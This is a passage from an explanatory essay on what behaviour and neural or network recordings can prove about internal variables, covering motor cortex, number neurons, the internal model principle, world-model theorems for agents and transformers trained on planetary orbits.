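A similar dispute began decades earlier about the motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that sends commands towards the spinal cord and muscles. From the early 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from it while monkeys moved their arms freely to targets, and found that many cells fired most for a particular direction of hand movement. In a later sample of 290 cells, the direction of the target was the best single predictor of firing for 47 per cent, and the hand's velocity for 40 per cent. These results suggested that the motor cortex might specify where the hand should go, while lower centres controlled the muscles.

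In 2000 Emanuel Todorov showed that cells which simply activate muscles would produce many of the same correlations. Muscles behave somewhat like springs in thick oil, so a command to move the hand has to overcome their stiffness and resistance as well as the arm's inertia. In simplified form, the command has to supply

F + ma + bv + kx,

where F is the force that the hand exerts on an object, a, v and x are its acceleration, velocity and position, m is the arm's effective mass, and b and k measure the muscles' resistance and stiffness.

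Suppose m is 1 kilogram, b is 10 newtons for each metre per second and k is 50 newtons per metre. The hand makes a 20-centimetre reach through its resting position, with nothing to push against. Halfway, x is zero, and a is zero because the hand is at its peak speed. If that speed is 0.5 metres per second, the velocity term makes up the whole command of 5 newtons. By the end of the reach, the position term has also risen to 5 newtons, so the command depends strongly on both velocity and position. If the monkey makes the same reach ten times more slowly, the position term still reaches 5 newtons, but the velocity term never exceeds 0.5 newtons. A cell that carried the muscle command would therefore seem to signal a mixture of velocity and position in the fast task, and almost only position in the slow one.

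Todorov also tested the method of sorting cells by their best predictor, using artificial cells that had no separate signal for direction. The correct share of "direction cells" was therefore zero, but the method classified 43 per cent as direction cells when he processed the data in the usual way, and 26 per cent when he used the raw spikes. Georgopoulos and James Ashe replied that leaving out the processing barely changed their own result, which went from 47 to 43 per cent. But two versions of a method can agree and both be biased, and testing for bias requires data with a known answer, such as Todorov's.

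Daniel Moran and Andrew Schwartz, who had recorded from monkeys drawing spirals, objected that real muscles lose most of their springiness when inactive, whereas the muscles in Todorov's model did not. Todorov repeated the calculation with a much more detailed muscle model and got similar results for the spirals. The exchange shows that we should expect a correlation with hand velocity under both accounts, so finding one doesn't tell us which is right. The exchange doesn't prove that these cells only control muscles. A better test would have the monkey make the same hand movement against different loads. A signal for the hand's path should stay the same, while a command to the muscles should change with F.

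### Neurons that prefer three

Hand velocity is a physical property of the hand, but some neurons in monkeys seem to follow something more abstract, the number of things in view. In a typical experiment, a monkey sees a group of dots for 0.8 seconds, waits for a second, and then sees another group. It has to release a lever if both groups have the same number of dots. The experimenters vary the size and arrangement of the dots so that the monkey can't rely on a particular pattern. A cell might fire most for three dots, less for two or four, and less still for one or five.

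In *The Calculating Brain*, Nieder (2025) regards such cells as the units the brain uses to represent number. Different cells respond most strongly to different numbers, so together they cover the whole range. According to Nieder, they respond to the number of items whatever the items look like, and whether they appear together or one after another. They are most common in the prefrontal cortex, followed by the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), a part of the parietal cortex. VIP cells respond earliest, so Nieder thinks the brain probably extracts number there and passes it forward.

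A cell that prefers three dots might still be following a proxy. The neuroscientist Ben Harvey has suggested that the brain derives number from the amount of contrast in an image at different scales, which closely tracks the number of objects. Yang and Collignon (2025), in *The number sense*, doubt that the sense of number is based on vision. People blind from birth estimate numbers of sounds or touches about as well as sighted people, sometimes better, and make the same kinds of mistake. In both groups, brain scans show activity in the intraparietal sulcus, the fold that contains VIP. So image contrast can't be the whole basis of people's sense of number. These findings don't show what an individual cell in a monkey is following, though Nieder's point about items shown one after another makes a purely visual proxy less likely.

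In *Epistemological evaluation of evidence for ‘number’ neurons in the parietal cortex*, Goffart is unconvinced by the recordings. Two of the published example cells fired only three to six more spikes for their preferred number than for neighbouring numbers, over about 600 milliseconds. A receiving neuron gets hundreds or thousands of other spikes in that time. Goffart asks how it could pick out these few, and how they could lead the monkey to release a lever.

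Adding up the spikes of many cells would help here too. Suppose each cell fires 4 extra spikes for its preferred number, but its count also varies by about 4 from trial to trial. One cell's count is then an unreliable sign of the number. A hundred such cells would fire 400 extra spikes, and if their variations were independent, the total would vary by only about 40. But the receiving neuron would need strong connections from the right hundred cells, and Goffart is right that nobody has shown how it selects them.

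He also objects that the monkeys were all trained juveniles or adults, so training might have produced the tuning. He concludes that no data support an inborn number sense in monkeys and humans. Nieder, however, cites evidence that human babies can tell 4 from 12 about 50 hours after birth. Yang and Collignon endorse a 2025 review by Lorenzi and colleagues, which draws on behavioural and neural findings in newborn animals, including newly hatched chicks. This is good evidence that some sensitivity to number comes before training, but it doesn't show whether the tuned cells in a trained monkey's parietal cortex are responsible for that sensitivity.

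### Switching the number cells off

De Wind and colleagues tested that in 2017 by silencing parietal cells with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. Goffart describes the experiment in his critique. Two monkeys briefly saw two groups of dots. In the number task, they had to look towards the group with more red dots. In the colour task, which served as a comparison, they had to look towards the group whose colour was closer to red. Silencing VIP did not change performance on either task. Silencing the neighbouring lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where some cells fire more as the number of items increases, reduced correct choices by less than 5 per cent on the number task and by less than 10 per cent on the colour task.

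The small loss after silencing LIP is not specific to number, and Goffart suggests that it might come from blurred or double vision. If number judgements need VIP, silencing VIP should impair them, but it did not. Goffart argues that this result should lead us to question, or even reject, the idea that these areas are involved in processing number.

That reasoning shows that the monkeys could do this task without the silenced part of VIP, but VIP may still contribute when it is working. Prefrontal cells also respond to number and might have been enough for the task. This task differed from the one that produced the tuning curves, in which monkeys had to remember a particular number and recognise it again. Choosing the larger of two groups doesn't require the brain to assign a number to either, just as a balance can show which of two parcels is heavier without giving the weight of either.

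De Wind and colleagues still considered their results consistent with a parietal region that specialises in comparing many kinds of magnitude. That is hard to reconcile with the VIP result, which gives no positive support for any role in comparison. So far, the recordings show that VIP cells carry information about number, but the one attempt to show that monkeys depend on this information found no evidence that they do.

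Adding activity could be more informative than removing it, because a backup elsewhere in the brain would be less likely to hide the effect. As in the experiment that shifted monkeys' reports of motion, researchers could stimulate the LIP cells that fire more for larger groups and see whether the monkey overestimates the number of dots on the screen. According to Goffart, nobody has done this yet.

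## Can behaviour alone ever prove an internal variable?

Some theorems in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines on target, show that a system must contain a particular thing if it achieves a particular result. These theorems make it possible to learn about the inside of a system without recording from it or silencing any part of it.

### Cancelling a push exactly

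Suppose a car with cruise control starts down a long, even hill. Let x be the car's speed minus the chosen speed, u the effect of changes in the throttle, and d the effect of the slope. In suitable units,

x′ = −x + u + d,

where −x is the air resistance that pulls the speed back towards its old value. If d is 1 and the controller does nothing, x settles at 1.

A controller could respond in proportion to the error, with u = −9x. Then x′ = −10x + 1, and x settles at 0.1. Setting u = −99x cuts the error to 0.01, but no setting brings it to zero, because without an error this controller would do nothing to counter the hill.

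Another controller adds up the error over time, as the eye's integrator adds up velocity. It stores a number z that changes at the rate z′ = x, and it sets u = −kz. Because z keeps changing unless x is zero, the car can settle only at x = 0. There kz = d, so z = d/k. With k = 2, z settles at 0.5 on this hill and at 1.5 on a hill that pushes three times as hard. The controller has no slope sensor, but one of its internal states holds the size of the push.

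Any controller that receives only x must have a state of this kind. If x stays at exactly zero, u must equal −d at every moment, but the controller receives only zeros, so it must produce −d by itself. For a constant push, it needs a state that holds its value. For rolling hills with d = sin 0.1t, it needs a part that can oscillate at that frequency without any input. The integral controller has no such part, so its error keeps swinging between about −0.05 and 0.05.

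Engineers call this the internal model principle. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states informally that a good controller "incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate ..." it has to track.

The argument so far has a gap, because a controller might receive more than x. With a slope sensor, it could set u = −d and store nothing. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) closed the gap by requiring the controller to keep working when the system changes slightly. If the throttle loses 10 per cent of its effect, the car with the slope sensor gets −0.9 where it needs −1, and an error of 0.1 remains. The integral controller still brings the error to zero, with z at 0.56. Francis and Wonham proved that regulation can survive such changes only if the controller receives feedback about the error and has a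 model of the disturbance inside the feedback loop. They returned to the idea in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

### What the proof assumes

Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls the internal model principle a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own assumptions. Francis and Wonham's theorem covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. To apply it, someone must already have divided the system into a controller and the thing it controls, and the disturbances must belong to a known class, such as all constant pushes. Sontag also points out that some extra condition, such as robustness, is unavoidable, because a system whose output is always zero will always be on target but contains no model of anything.

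The error must also go to zero, not just become small. This is hard to check in practice, because a controller with u = −999x has no memory but leaves an error of only 0.001. On a steady hill, an ordinary speedometer would show the same speed with either this controller or the integral one. When the road levels off, though, the integral controller still holds z = 0.5, so its car drops below the chosen speed for a while. The other car eases back to the chosen speed from just above it.

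*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a later version of the theorem for more general systems. That version assumes that the controller runs without input once the system is on target. This assumption fails if there is noise and the target allows some margin, because the controller has to keep reacting to stay within it. The paper also points out that the "model" in this theorem is a mathematical map defined by the theorist and need not be a separate mechanism in the controller. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls an exact internal copy of outside signals unrealistic in practice, but counts integral control as the theory's clearest success. Constant pushes are the most convincing case because the required "model" is so simple.

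### How bacteria return to baseline

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. When the level of an attractive chemical rises, the bacterium tumbles less. If the level then stays constant, tumbling returns to its earlier rate. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues varied the amounts of the proteins that control this behaviour. The baseline tumbling rate and the time taken to return to it changed considerably, but each population's tumbling rate still returned precisely to its own baseline.

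As *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* explains, Yi and colleagues attributed this precision to integral feedback in 2000. The likely integrator is the number of methyl groups, small chemical tags, on the bacterium's receptors. An enzyme called CheR adds the tags and another, CheB, removes them. In a simplified model, CheR adds tags at a fixed rate r, and CheB removes them at a rate bA, where A is the receptors' activity. The number of tags m then changes at the rate

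m′ = r − bA.

It stops changing only when A = r/b, whatever the level of the chemical. If a cell makes twice as much CheR, r doubles, and so does the activity the cell returns to. The return is still exact, as Alon and colleagues found.

*Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions another way cells can adapt, the incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a chemical affects the output by two routes with opposite effects. If the slower route is exactly as strong as the faster one, the output eventually returns to baseline. But if the cell makes too little of a protein and the slower route loses 10 per cent of its strength, a tenth of the faster route's effect remains. Alon's experiment therefore counts against any mechanism that relies on such a match, which repeated measurements on normal bacteria could not have done.

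The behaviour doesn't show which molecules do the integrating. Sontag works through a model of *E. coli* with one equation for free receptors and another for receptors bound to the chemical. Adding the two equations cancels the terms that contain the chemical, and the total number of receptors changes at a rate equal to the output error. The integrator in this model is therefore the sum of the two concentrations and neither one alone, so someone looking for a single integrating molecule would miss it. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* places the integrator in the addition and removal of methyl groups, which researchers could learn only from the chemistry. The parts may also differ between species. According to *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011), most bacteria have several versions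 of *E. coli*'s proteins and more complex pathways.

The return is also unlikely to be perfect. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be enough for a cell. In the car example, a slightly leaky integrator with z′ = x − 0.02z would leave an error of about 0.01. The bacteria's behaviour is good evidence for a state that accumulates error and loses little of it, but not for an ideal integrator.

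### Must every good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a much broader claim in the title of a paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's response to it together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy.

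Suppose a room can be cold, mild or hot, and its regulator has a fan and two identical heaters. The regulator can bring the room to 20°C every time by turning on a heater when the room is cold, the fan when it is hot and nothing when it is mild. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the heaters does equally well. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state, and they called this mapping from states to responses a model.

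Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the theorem therefore covers only some good regulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the fixed response could be the same for every state. If opening a certain valve always brought the room to 20°C, a regulator that only opened the valve would count as a model of the room, even though it would carry no information about the room.

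Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what "model" means. On their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can assign beliefs to its states that change consistently as new input arrives. Suppose a room has to stay between 19 and 25°C. It warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, and the thermostat switches at 22°C. An observer can treat the "on" state as the belief that the room is between 19 and 24°C, and the "off" state as the belief that it is between 20 and 25°C. If the room starts in any of these combinations of thermostat state and temperature, it will never leave the permitted range.

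The repaired theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer has to assign it one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this, call such models trivial, and say that the observer imposes the model from outside. The theorem therefore can't prove that a regulator has an internal variable, since nothing inside a doorstop varies.

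### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask more of the agent and prove more about it. Their agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities. (Researchers use the term for several other things too, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".)

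The theorem is about agents that can pursue goals with many steps. An observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watches its first move. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time the agent pushes it, and the observer doesn't know this number. The agent has to push the door ten times, but first it steps left or right. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

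If k is 6, stepping right succeeds with probability 0.65 and stepping left with 0.35, so a perfect agent steps right. If k is 7, stepping left succeeds with probability 0.62 and stepping right with 0.38, so the agent steps left. The observer raises k from 0 and sees the agent switch sides at 7. The agent would switch there only if the probability of the door opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the switch would narrow that range to between 0.694 and 0.704. The observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

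An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals, and suppose that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate of a probability p will then be wrong by at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. For p = 0.01 it is 0.015, so the agent could treat such rare events as impossible and still meet the standard. They also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that cares only about its next step, because it needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

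The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the probabilities it recovered were accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Does the agent use the recovered model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent can't be trained without learning a world model. But they say they have proved that the model exists in the agent's policy, the rule that links situations and goals to actions, and "not its specific use". The box that looks up landing speeds in a table shows the difference. Anyone can calculate the strength of gravity from its answers, since 19.8² / (2 × 20) = 9.8, but the box doesn't store this number as a separate quantity or use it to find an answer.

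An agent could pass the observer's test in the same way. Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the number of goals the proof needs is roughly proportional to n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In the random environment, with n = 100, 5 actions and 20 states, that is about 100 × 5 × 20², or 200,000 goals. A table with a first move for each goal, plus 400 entries for how to get from each state to every other, would be enough. The observer could recover all the probabilities from this agent's choices, even though the agent would only look up moves.

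A table covering every possible goal would soon outgrow any physical memory, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth (Cifuentes, 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). An agent that handles all those goals must work out its moves from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect shared internal structure, but it depends on a memory limit that the theorem doesn't include. The compact structure also doesn't have to contain a separate state for each probability.

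Changing the environment would be a more direct test. Suppose the door starts to stick, and the agent sees this a few times while pursuing one goal. If its choices for all the other goals that involve the door then change at once, that would suggest a single stored estimate, as with the speaker who learns that F means "is bald". Richens and colleagues' proof cannot use this kind of evidence because it assumes that the probabilities never change.

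A further limit applies to physical quantities, because Newton's law, conservation of energy and least action all predict the same fall for a stone. An agent could use any of them to plan its throws, and an observer would recover the same probabilities from its choices. The theorem can therefore show that an agent has learned how things move, but not whether it represents force, energy or neither.

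### Replies and extensions

Other researchers soon weakened the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes extended it to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their environment. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also covers partly hidden environments, provided the observer can reset the agent and test it again.

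Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to requiring that the agent be good at every goal up to a certain depth. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions only from its current state and goal will do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently deep goal. They propose testing one transition at a time instead, such as the door opening when pushed. They show that the agent's behaviour fixes an accurate estimate of the probability of any transition it passes on, but that for other transitions any model built from its behaviour must differ from the real environment. The tester must already know the true probability, because the test compares the estimate with it.

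Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closest to proving an internal variable. Suppose a robot reaches one of two junctions that look identical. At the first, the left turn leads to a charger 80 per cent of the time and the right turn 20 per cent. At the second, these figures are reversed. A robot in the same internal state at both junctions has to choose the same way at both, so it will find the charger half the time on average. If a robot does reliably better, some internal state must differ between the junctions and affect its choice.

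That is an internal variable, inferred from behaviour alone. The proof doesn't require the robot to be perfect, and a table is not a counterexample, because it can't give two answers to the same entry. But the variable might stand for the junction, the number of turns so far or the colour of a carpet the robot crossed on the way. Nayebi also stresses that the result depends on the tasks. An agent doesn't have to distinguish situations that no task treats differently. Even if two agents store only the distinctions they need, their states will match only up to relabelling.

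### What a proof from behaviour needs

Proving an internal variable from behaviour requires observing the system under many conditions. On a single hill, a car with a fixed throttle setting could hold its speed as well as one with an integrator, but it would fail to do so on different hills. A car that sets its throttle using a slope sensor could handle different hills, but would slow down if its throttle were weakened. Similarly, researchers learned more about the one-third power law once they changed the shapes that people drew.

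A proof from behaviour also needs a limit on what the system can do. The cruise control must have no other source of information that would survive a change in the throttle, and the robot must not be able to see a sign at the junction. For a brain, such limits are usually assumptions that need their own evidence, which often has to come from anatomy.

Even then, the conclusion is only about structure, and leaves open the scale of the stored number and where the integrator is. A cruise control with z′ = 2x and u = −z would drive the same as the one with z′ = x and u = −2z, but on the first hill its stored number would settle at 1 instead of 0.5. The integrator might also be outside the electronics. If a motor turns the throttle at a rate proportional to the error, the throttle's angle is the sum of past errors. Robinson's argument for the eye's integrator had the same limit, and researchers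 needed recordings and lesions to locate that integrator.

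## Does a network that predicts orbits compute forces?

Planetary motion is a good test for an internal variable because physicists know the right answer and two different ways to reach it. Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line joining them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Someone who has fitted the ellipse to past positions can predict later ones by continuing around it. Newton explained these patterns by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun and r is the distance between them. His law lets one calculate the force at the planet's present position, work out how it bends the path over a short time, and repeat. An artificial network could use either method, and researchers can read every number inside it.

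### Two ways to take the next step

Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration towards the star 1/r². Its last two positions, 0.2 time units apart, were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If no force acted, it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration of 1 pulls it back by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199). Kepler's method moves the planet another 0.2 radians round the circle, which also gives (0.980, 0.199). The answers differ by about 0.0001, and a shorter time step would make the difference smaller.

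A program can produce perfect Newtonian orbits without calculating a force by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at any time. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) generated the training data for *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* this way.

They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these orbits. The data covered 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The researchers recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned each position into a pair of symbols, or tokens, and trained the network to predict the next ones. The data contained 20 billion tokens, and the network had 109 million adjustable weights.

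Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. One step ahead, the mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeated the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learned new tasks, rather than looking for forces inside it. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should quickly learn other tasks that depend on the same mechanics. They called the test an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another.

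The test uses six numbers that describe a planet's state in Newton's theory: two masses, two position coordinates and two velocity components. The researchers made 100 small data sets. For each one, they chose a random weighted sum of the six numbers and calculated its value at one point in each of 100 orbits. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each data set, continuing its training on the new task, and had all 100 copies make predictions for the same unseen orbits. For comparison, they trained a simple model, the "oracle", on the same tasks but gave it the six numbers directly.

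If two planets are in nearly the same state, the oracle will give them nearly the same value in every task, and a network that relies on the state should do the same. If we plot the differences between the network's predictions against the differences between the oracle's, the points should then fall on a 45-degree line. The results were far from this line. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

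The researchers also fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force itself. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They then fine-tuned it to output only the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its outputs followed. One sample of outputs gave

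F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂).

Another gave cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. An oracle with the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but they probably read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which is a single fixed function, so the formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits its outputs well.

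The force test may also require information that the orbits don't contain. Light and heavy planets follow the same path round a much heavier star, so a planet's mass, and hence the force on it, can't be worked out from its positions, even with Newton's laws. But this can't explain all of the failures. When the researchers tested the direction and relative size of the forces in our solar system, they rescaled them so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their masses can be worked out from their paths. Its outputs gave m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

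Three language models from 2025 did poorly on a related test. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an orbit with 10 of its 450 force values, and asked for the rest without saying that the values were forces. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, so having a law available doesn't guarantee that a system will apply it.

### Did the fine-tuning erase the forces?

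Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) replied in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test had damaged what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and used a linear probe to estimate the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

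They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data contained many different masses. They argue that this let the network reduce its error by relying on constants and discarding information about speed and distance. In the units that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by only about 0.15, which seems a small drop to explain such a complete failure.

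Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In one case, the original network predicted a simulated supernova badly, and a linear probe for internal energy had an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced this error to 18 per cent, presumably because the network learned about the energy during the test.

This reply seriously weakens the argument that the original network had no information about force. But it doesn't show that the network used any such information, because several different descriptions of a system may be readable from the same activations. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed this out.

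### Two past points or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues offered a different diagnosis, starting with how the network represents positions. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are unrelated symbols, each with its own list of 768 random numbers, which training gradually adjusts. In Vafa's finished network, the best linear fit from these lists to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

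Liu and colleagues call such a poor map a "deal breaker", because a network can't work out gravity without accurate distances. But the complete network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have kept precise information about them in a less direct form. Internò and colleagues' results also suggest that later layers can recover the force reasonably well.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, with a single planet and a star of fixed mass, and made three changes. First, they gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. Second, they added random errors to the past positions during training, because a network that predicts from its own earlier predictions builds up errors. Without the added errors, the simulated planets often fell into the star or flew away. Third, they limited how many past positions the network received. Over a short time step, Newton's method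 needs only the last two.

They then trained linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's size, shape and direction. These are the approximate R² values in the best layer:

| Quantity | Network with 2 past points | Network with 100 past points |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the number of past points increased between these two lengths, force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse became easier. Networks given more past points also made more accurate long predictions. Liu and colleagues concluded that a short memory produces a Newtonian model, which computes forces, while a long memory produces a Keplerian model, which fits ellipses.

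### What is left of the label "Newtonian"?

In these orbits the force depends only on the planet's position. At (1.2, 0.9), for example, the distance is 1.5, so the force is always 1/1.5², or about 0.44. The network receives the position as an input, and its units compute many different curved functions of x and y. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function of position, including 1/r². Training the same probe on a network with random weights would be a useful control. Varying the star's mass, as Vafa and colleagues did, would also help, because the same position could then go with a force ten times as large.

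An accurate prediction can also be enough to make the force readable. In the circular orbit, the next horizontal position minus twice the present one plus the previous one is 0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007, or −0.0399. Dividing by the square of the time step, 0.2², gives −0.997, close to the true acceleration of −1. So if a layer contains the present and previous positions and a good prediction of the next, a linear probe can recover the components of the force, even if the network made its prediction by continuing an ellipse.

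A network that sees only two points could still use the ellipse. Every orbit in the data had the same gravity and the same time step, so two positions are normally enough to fix the ellipse. In the circular example, the planet covered 0.1997 in 0.2 time units, so its speed v was about 0.998. Half the length of the ellipse, a, follows from 1/a = 2/r − v², which gives 0.997, close to the true value of 1. Much of this information was also readable in the two-point network, where the R² for the ellipse was 0.9.

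A single Newtonian step would fail badly on some of these orbits. The most elongated of the small orbits is 1 unit long and passes within 0.1 units of the star, where the acceleration is 100. Over a time step of 0.2, a single step would move the planet by 100 × 0.2², or 4 units, four times the length of its orbit. A network that predicted this part of the orbit well would need many smaller steps or another method.

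Greater accuracy over long stretches doesn't show which method a network uses either, because a network given 100 points could average out errors in its estimates whether it used forces or ellipses.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not intervene on the force. A direct test would change the activations to double the force the probe reads. If the network uses this value in a Newtonian step, the next point it predicts from (1, 0) should then be about 0.04 closer to the star. Researchers could also give the planet a sudden push halfway through a sequence of 100 points. A network that fits one ellipse to the whole sequence would mispredict the planet's position until it had seen enough new points, while one that relies on the latest motion would adjust almost at once.

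For now, calling the two-point network "Newtonian" can mean that it predicts from the recent past alone, because its designers gave it nothing else, and that its activations carry precise information about acceleration. Calling that quantity "force" goes beyond the evidence, because the planets' masses never varied and so force and acceleration can't be distinguished. The network may also fit neither label. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that networks can capture real regularities and predict reliably from them, while their internal representations often don't correspond to the natural variables of the system.

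### An earlier test with a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had already set out stricter criteria for saying that a network uses an intermediate quantity. They developed them on a task in which a network predicts y = wx from examples without being given w. If y is 6 when x is 2, the network can predict y for x = 4 by calculating that w is 3 and multiplying. It can also double y because x has doubled, without calculating w.

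Under these criteria, the quantity should be readable from the activations, and more readable in networks that predict better. It should also explain most of the variation in some layer's activations, and changing it in that layer should change the output predictably. The last requirement is hard to meet, and in the y = wx task the intervention worked fully in only 4 of 25 networks.

They then trained 25 small transformers to predict a mass bouncing on a spring without friction, given its past positions x and velocities v. If the spring's angular frequency is ω, the exact position after a time Δt is

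x cos ωΔt + (v/ω) sin ωΔt,

and a similar rule gives the velocity. The four multipliers in these rules form a small table, called a matrix exponential. The researchers compared this method with two approximate ones that work from rates of change and are reliable only over short times. To see why, suppose the mass starts at rest at x = 1. After half a cycle it should be at −1, but a calculation that keeps the starting force constant puts it at −3.9.

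The exact multipliers were the most readable, with an R² of up to 0.84, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the quantities in the other methods. The researchers then replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the multipliers alone. Eighteen of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 when the activations were reconstructed from the quantities in either of the other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the networks probably compute each state directly from the previous one using the exact rule.

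Doing better than guessing is a low standard, and the evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The researchers also accept that the networks may use other methods alongside this one. Still, they went further than the orbit studies by replacing the activations and checking the predictions.

In one control, they created artificial activations from the exact multipliers alone, and found that the quantities used in the two approximate methods could be read from these about as well as from the real networks. Those quantities could therefore be by-products of the exact method. Similarly, an R² of 0.9 for force in a network given 100 past points, or even 0.999 in one given two, might be a by-product of some other way of predicting the orbit.

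### Energy, rolling balls and cabinet doors

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, intervened on networks that predict motion, though on quantities other than force. For an orbit under inverse-square gravity, a linear probe read the energy from the network's activations with an R² of 0.80. They replaced the part of the activations that the probe used with its value from another state, then checked whether the next prediction changed to match. The correlation was −0.02. For angular momentum in another system with a central force, the probe's R² was 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.02.

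When they trained a new output on the same activations to report a quantity tied to the energy or angular momentum, overwriting did affect that output, with correlations of 0.39 and 1.00. They take this as evidence that the training objective decides whether a network uses a quantity. But we would expect an output trained to report a quantity to depend on it, just as a speedometer reading would start to have an effect if someone connected it to an alarm.

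Their result doesn't necessarily extend to forces. A network that has the position and velocity doesn't need the energy to find the next position, but Newton's method needs the force. Overwriting one direction in the activations may also leave other copies of a quantity intact, as Liao and Cao acknowledge. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that shifting a model's internal signal for direction of motion took about 20 coordinated changes.

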